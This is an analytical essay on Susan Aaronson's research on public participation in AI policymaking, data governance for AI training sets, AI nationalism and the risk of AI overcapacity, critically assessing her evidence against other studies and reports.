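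**Citizens' assemblies** address self-selection by inviting a random sample of the public. Organisers give participants information and time to discuss it, then ask for their views. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, ran a national online assembly on AI in 2023. Its 40 paid participants heard from experts and discussed uses of AI such as facial recognition and health records. Aaronson says people who attend such assemblies generally come away understanding AI and feeling heard. However, 40 people is a small sample, and because foundations funded the project, no official had to respond to it.

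Aaronson writes that France, the European Union and Taiwan have held AI assemblies too. Her references for France and the EU appear to describe ordinary calls for comment, so they do not show that either held an assembly. Her more detailed examples come from companies. Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss online bullying, with a control group of similar size that did not deliberate. This is a strong design, but Aaronson reports no results from it.

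In another project, a representative group of Americans drafted principles for Anthropic's language model Claude. The organisers found that a model trained on these principles was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's own, and equally capable at core tasks. The result suggests that public input can improve a product, but governments rarely commit to using such input as directly as Anthropic did.

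In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson gives most weight to **citizen science**, in which volunteers help to collect or analyse research data. She argues that it makes contributors feel valued and could bring in a broader range of people. She also sees serious drawbacks, because the data may be inaccurate or unrepresentative and many people may regard the work as too demanding or suitable only for scientists. Her examples from Taiwan and New Zealand are online policy debates, which resemble town halls more than scientific fieldwork, so the case for using citizen science to consult people on AI policy is weak.

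**AI tools for deliberation** have some experimental support. Aaronson and Moreno describe a Carnegie Mellon University study of a system that links many small conversations so that a large group can reach a joint decision. Two groups of 75 people tried both this system and an ordinary chat room. More than 80 per cent felt "more heard" in the new system, and participants also rated it as more productive. However, they were judging how well other participants had heard them, and a government could run such a discussion well and still ignore the outcome.

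The Hub had less success with a similar tool. At a conference in December 2023, it worked with the firm Consensus AI to look for agreement on how to govern the data behind generative AI. Aaronson observed little consensus among attendees, although they agreed on several practical ways to reduce the problems.

Aaronson and Moreno also suggest using language models to summarise large numbers of comments. This would save time in a big consultation, but none of the three governments received more comments than a small team could read. The governments instead had trouble attracting varied comments and explaining what they did with them.

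Most of these remedies change who speaks or how, but the recommendation that officials show how they responded deals most directly with the failure the Hub describes. Aaronson and Moreno cite figures showing that only 32 per cent of people across the wealthy countries of the OECD think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. Australia's interim response shows that a government can publish a reasoned reply within six months. Such a reply would not make the respondents more representative, but officials could write one without new technology or a new institution.

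Neither paper identifies a government that has changed its procedures because of this advice. In the one later consultation that Aaronson mentions, the French government invited public comments before the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 and said it would use them to shape the agenda. She found no evidence that it had done so.

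## What has Aaronson argued about data and national AI policy?

Besides studying who gets a say in AI policy, Aaronson has written about what the policy should contain. Since TRAILS began, she has concentrated on how governments regulate the data behind AI systems and favour their own AI industries. She credits TRAILS with part of the funding for *Data Disquiet*, *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* and *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, all from 2024, and for *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025). NSF's public access repository has a record or a copy of each. Her magazine article on AI overcapacity includes her TRAILS title but doesn't credit TRAILS with funding.

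### How poor data can make a chatbot unreliable

In *Data Disquiet*, Aaronson attributes chatbots' false statements, known as hallucinations, to faulty data sets and to wrong assumptions in the models. Developers combine data they own, license or generate by computer with data they scrape, or copy from websites with an automated program. They filter the combined data, and the model learns from it which words are likely to follow others.

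A model learns the faults in its training text along with the facts. A scrape captures the web at one moment, so it goes out of date, and developers struggle to find forgeries in so large a collection. Scrapes also miss sites that block scrapers and people who are not online. In 2022, 34 per cent of the world's population had never used the internet. About 40 per cent of Africans used it, compared with 80 to 90 per cent of people in Europe and the Americas. A model may therefore be trained on plenty of text about Paris but very little about rural Malawi.

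Chatbots may add to the problem as their output spreads across the web. Aaronson cites Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that training one model on text from another causes "irreversible defects", because the variety of the original material gradually disappears.

Better data would reduce errors but not end them, since a model can combine accurate sentences into a false one. In Aaronson's opening example, Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused to pay, and a tribunal ordered a partial refund. Aaronson does not trace the chatbot's mistake to faulty training data.

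### Why separate rules leave gaps

Governments mostly regulate data by type. Japan and Singapore let developers copy copyrighted works for data analysis, the EU lets owners refuse, and American courts apply the general doctrine of fair use. Privacy laws often require consent, but developers who scrape data have no contact with the people it comes from, and those people can hardly prove that a model used it. Italy's regulator banned ChatGPT in 2023 until OpenAI announced privacy controls.

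Volunteers on open websites have even less protection. Wikipedia's contributors complained that chatbots were cannibalising the site. When Reddit began charging outside developers for data access, its unpaid moderators protested because they lost applications they relied on. Aaronson found no country that had settled whether developers should pay such sites or their contributors.

Under this arrangement, nobody is responsible for the quality of the whole collection. A developer could license every article, get consent from every person, and still train a model on data that leave out most of Africa. Scraping also takes data from many countries at once, but the trade negotiations on cross-border data that Aaronson examined did not cover scraping.

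She therefore wants governments to take a systemic approach, regulating data by purpose as well as by type and bringing together different agencies and the people affected. The goal would be data sets that are accurate, complete, representative and open to scrutiny. To encourage openness, she suggests that companies report quarterly on the data they acquire and how they use it, and that outside auditors check the data's provenance (where it came from and how developers changed it). She acknowledges that such corporate rules would not cover government bodies or privately held firms.

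The proposal doesn't resolve a conflict between protection and completeness. If owners and individuals gain stronger rights to refuse the use of their data, developers will have less complete data. In 2023, 306 of the 1,000 most popular websites already blocked OpenAI's scraping program. "Complete" also needs a limit, because no data set can contain everything. The EU's AI Act has a more workable standard for high-risk systems, whose data should be complete "in view of the intended purpose". Agreement may still be hard to reach, as attendees at the Hub's December 2023 conference found.

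### Why developers keep their data secret

AI developers used to disclose more about their training data. In 2018 OpenAI named the collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books it had used to train a model. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of how it had built the data set, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Meta listed the data sources for its first Llama model, including Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied 67 per cent of the data, but described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix of publicly available sources.

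The competitive reason is valid, because a rival could copy an expensive data set without paying to develop it. Confidential audits would largely solve this problem, but they wouldn't serve Aaronson's other aim of letting other scientists reproduce the model. The safety reason is stronger for a model's weights than for its data sources, since a list of websites is of little help to a criminal.

Lawsuits give AI companies another motive to keep their data sources secret. Authors and the *New York Times* have sued OpenAI over its use of their work, and a published list of sources would help other owners do the same. Aaronson reports the lawsuits but does not present them as a cause of secrecy.

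Disclosure law has moved only partway towards her proposals. According to Aaronson's 2025 summary, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to explain how they obtained, labelled and processed their data. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, must summarise the copyrighted material they used. Most countries had no such requirement, and the United States had only guidelines.

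These duties would help copyright owners more than people worried about hallucinations, because a summary of sources does not show whether the data are accurate. Aaronson recommends BLOOM and OLMo, two models whose developers disclose more about their data, but gives no evidence that these models make fewer mistakes.

### Why data policy and AI policy remain separate

In *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, an essay for CIGI, Aaronson asks why governments regulate data and AI separately. She draws on laws, trade negotiations and the Hub's mapping of data governance. She notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned data 76 times but contained little about governing it beyond protecting personal data and intellectual property. She credits China with doing the most to connect data and AI regulation, because it requires providers of generative AI to use lawful sources and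 to improve the accuracy and diversity of their training data.

Part of her explanation is that data are unusually hard to regulate. The same data can be both a commercial asset and a public good, and outsiders know little about what data firms hold or what those data are worth. The rest of her explanation is political. About 90 members of the World Trade Organization have been negotiating rules on digital trade, but their July 2024 text had no binding commitment on the free flow of data and did not mention AI. The United States had promoted such commitments since 1997, but withdrew its support for some of them in late 2023 to leave itself room to regulate its large technology firms.

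Aaronson ends by calling for shared international rules but does not give detailed recommendations. Without such rules, she warns, developers will struggle to build good data sets, AI will remain flawed, and users may lose trust and turn to other methods. The last prediction is doubtful, because she had observed in *Data Disquiet* that people keep using chatbots despite their errors. Shared rules on data flows would give developers more legal certainty, but they would not require anyone to check the data for accuracy.

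### What she means by AI nationalism

Policymakers who want control over AI often speak of "AI sovereignty". Aaronson quotes the scholar Luca Belli, who defines it as a country's capacity to "understand, develop, and regulate AI systems". She prefers the term "AI nationalism" for policies that make it harder for foreigners to produce or sell AI, whether or not officials intend this. For example, a government increases its AI sovereignty by buying computers for its universities, and practises AI nationalism if it also stops a rival country from buying chips.

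Aaronson focuses on policies that affect data and computing infrastructure, and acknowledges that her cases are selective. The 2025 article also covers limits on investment.

| Policy | Example | Possible effect abroad | Governments' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | As of 2024, the EU let personal data flow freely to 15 countries whose protection it judged adequate | Firms elsewhere need special arrangements | Protecting personal data |
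| Local storage | Russia makes firms store certain data about its citizens in Russia | Costs rise, especially for smaller cloud providers | Privacy, security or jobs |
| Limits on data sales | The United States restricts sales of sensitive personal data to countries such as China | Developers there lose a source of data | National security |
| Export controls | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of advanced chips or the machines that make them | Chinese developers have less computing power | Preventing military use and repression |
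| Subsidised computing | The EU reserves its "AI factories" for European users | Foreign firms miss the subsidy | Helping researchers and start-ups |

Her definition does not depend on intent, so it covers a privacy law as well as a chip embargo. She partly corrects for this by considering separately whether officials designed each policy to impede foreigners or to help domestic firms. Only the American limits on data sales and the chip controls were clearly designed to impede foreigners.

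The same difficulty affects her work on AI protectionism, one of the projects she directs at the Hub, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet on AI Nationalism*. Trade agreements restrict protectionist tools such as tariffs and subsidies but allow exceptions for privacy, public health and national security. Aaronson thinks these exceptions could cover privacy laws and chip controls, but considers it unclear whether they cover local data storage rules. She says other countries may be able to challenge computing subsidies.

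She also lists the EU's rules on data disclosure as potentially trade-distorting, because most of the developers they affect are American or Chinese. Yet in *Data Disquiet* she asks governments for more disclosure. The two positions are compatible if the same rules apply to everyone, because a policy may burden foreign firms more than domestic ones and still be worth having.

### Does AI nationalism backfire?

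The best evidence for this comes from the chip controls. China had told state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. Seventeen Chinese city governments later offered start-ups vouchers for computing time as chip shortages raised costs. Western suppliers lost sales. In the 2025 article, Aaronson also cites a World Bank study that found American restrictions had reduced innovation in both countries.

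The wider economic research is less clear. Some economists found that competition from Chinese imports led European firms to innovate more, while others found that it reduced innovation in the United States. Aaronson concedes that there is "no clear answer", but her conclusion that "AI internationalism is in everyone's interest" goes further than her evidence.

Aaronson's argument about inequality is stronger. The US government spent an estimated $3.1 billion on AI research in 2024, and Saudi Arabia announced plans to invest $40 billion. Most countries can't compete at this level, so they must buy AI from the countries that subsidise it. She also cites official advice in Australia and the Netherlands that warned of dependence on a few American companies.

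Dependence is also the main argument for AI sovereignty. In Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026), Wyckoff, Kyosovska and colleagues say governments' aims are often legitimate and include security, resilience, competitiveness and the inclusion of national languages and cultures. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, recommends sovereign AI strategies to countries that cannot match the two leaders. These countries have reason to be cautious about internationalism because, as the chip controls show, a supplier may cut them off. Wyckoff and colleagues prefer "managed interdependence" to self-sufficiency, and share Aaronson's concern that sovereignty can become a cover for protectionism.

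In her 2025 article, Aaronson considers whether the United States is pursuing beggar-thy-neighbour policies, which benefit one country at another's expense. The United States has restricted China's access to chips, personal data and investment, and in her view has gone further than any other nation. She finds it inconsistent that it does not treat Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates the same way, since they are also authoritarian. American officials would answer that they object to China's military use of AI, and that authoritarian governments do not all pose the same threat.

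The label fits only partly. If the World Bank study is right, the restrictions have reduced innovation in the United States as well as in China, so the United States has not gained in that respect. Officials may accept less innovation for the sake of security, but Aaronson says little about how large the security benefit would have to be to justify the loss.

### Was she right about overcapacity?

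In July 2024, Aaronson extended her criticism of state support in a *Fortune* article, *AI could become the ‘new steel’ as overcapacity risk goes unnoticed*, which TRAILS republished. Governments kept steelmakers in business for strategic reasons even when the world had too much steel. More than 60 countries were spending public money on AI, and she warned that together they could produce more of it than anyone needed.

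She feared that governments would then dump surplus AI abroad, where criminals could get it more easily. Firms might abandon safety measures to attract investors, countries might hoard data, and other technologies might go without funding.

The comparison with steel is hard to test. Analysts can compare steelmaking capacity with sales, both in tonnes, but Aaronson proposes no equivalent measure for AI. The number of countries with AI programmes does not show how much capacity they have built. She has continued the work, listing AI overcapacity among her research projects by April 2025. She also chose it as a theme for a keynote address, according to an interview in EAEPE's *The Mixed Political Economy of AI*.

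Since her warning, others have raised similar concerns about much larger sums. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) estimates that meeting the growth in demand for AI computing would require $500 billion a year in new data centres, and that companies would need $2 trillion in revenue to support this spending. It also cites Deutsche Bank's September 2025 warning that such spending could not continue indefinitely. Storm argued in *Russell's Teapot* (2026) that the AI boom had peaked, pointing to cash shortages at important AI firms, a growing price war and strained lenders.

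Critics now warn of this risk, but their warnings do not establish that supply has exceeded demand. A company can lose money while having more customers than it can serve, and prices can fall because computing has become cheaper to provide. Data centres standing idle for lack of customers would be better evidence.

The later warnings also deal mainly with private investment, whereas Aaronson was most concerned about governments. Wyckoff and colleagues come closest to supporting her argument, warning that sovereign AI programmes can lead to "duplicative or stranded public investment". That could happen even during a global shortage of computing power, if each government built a system that its own firms and agencies did not use.
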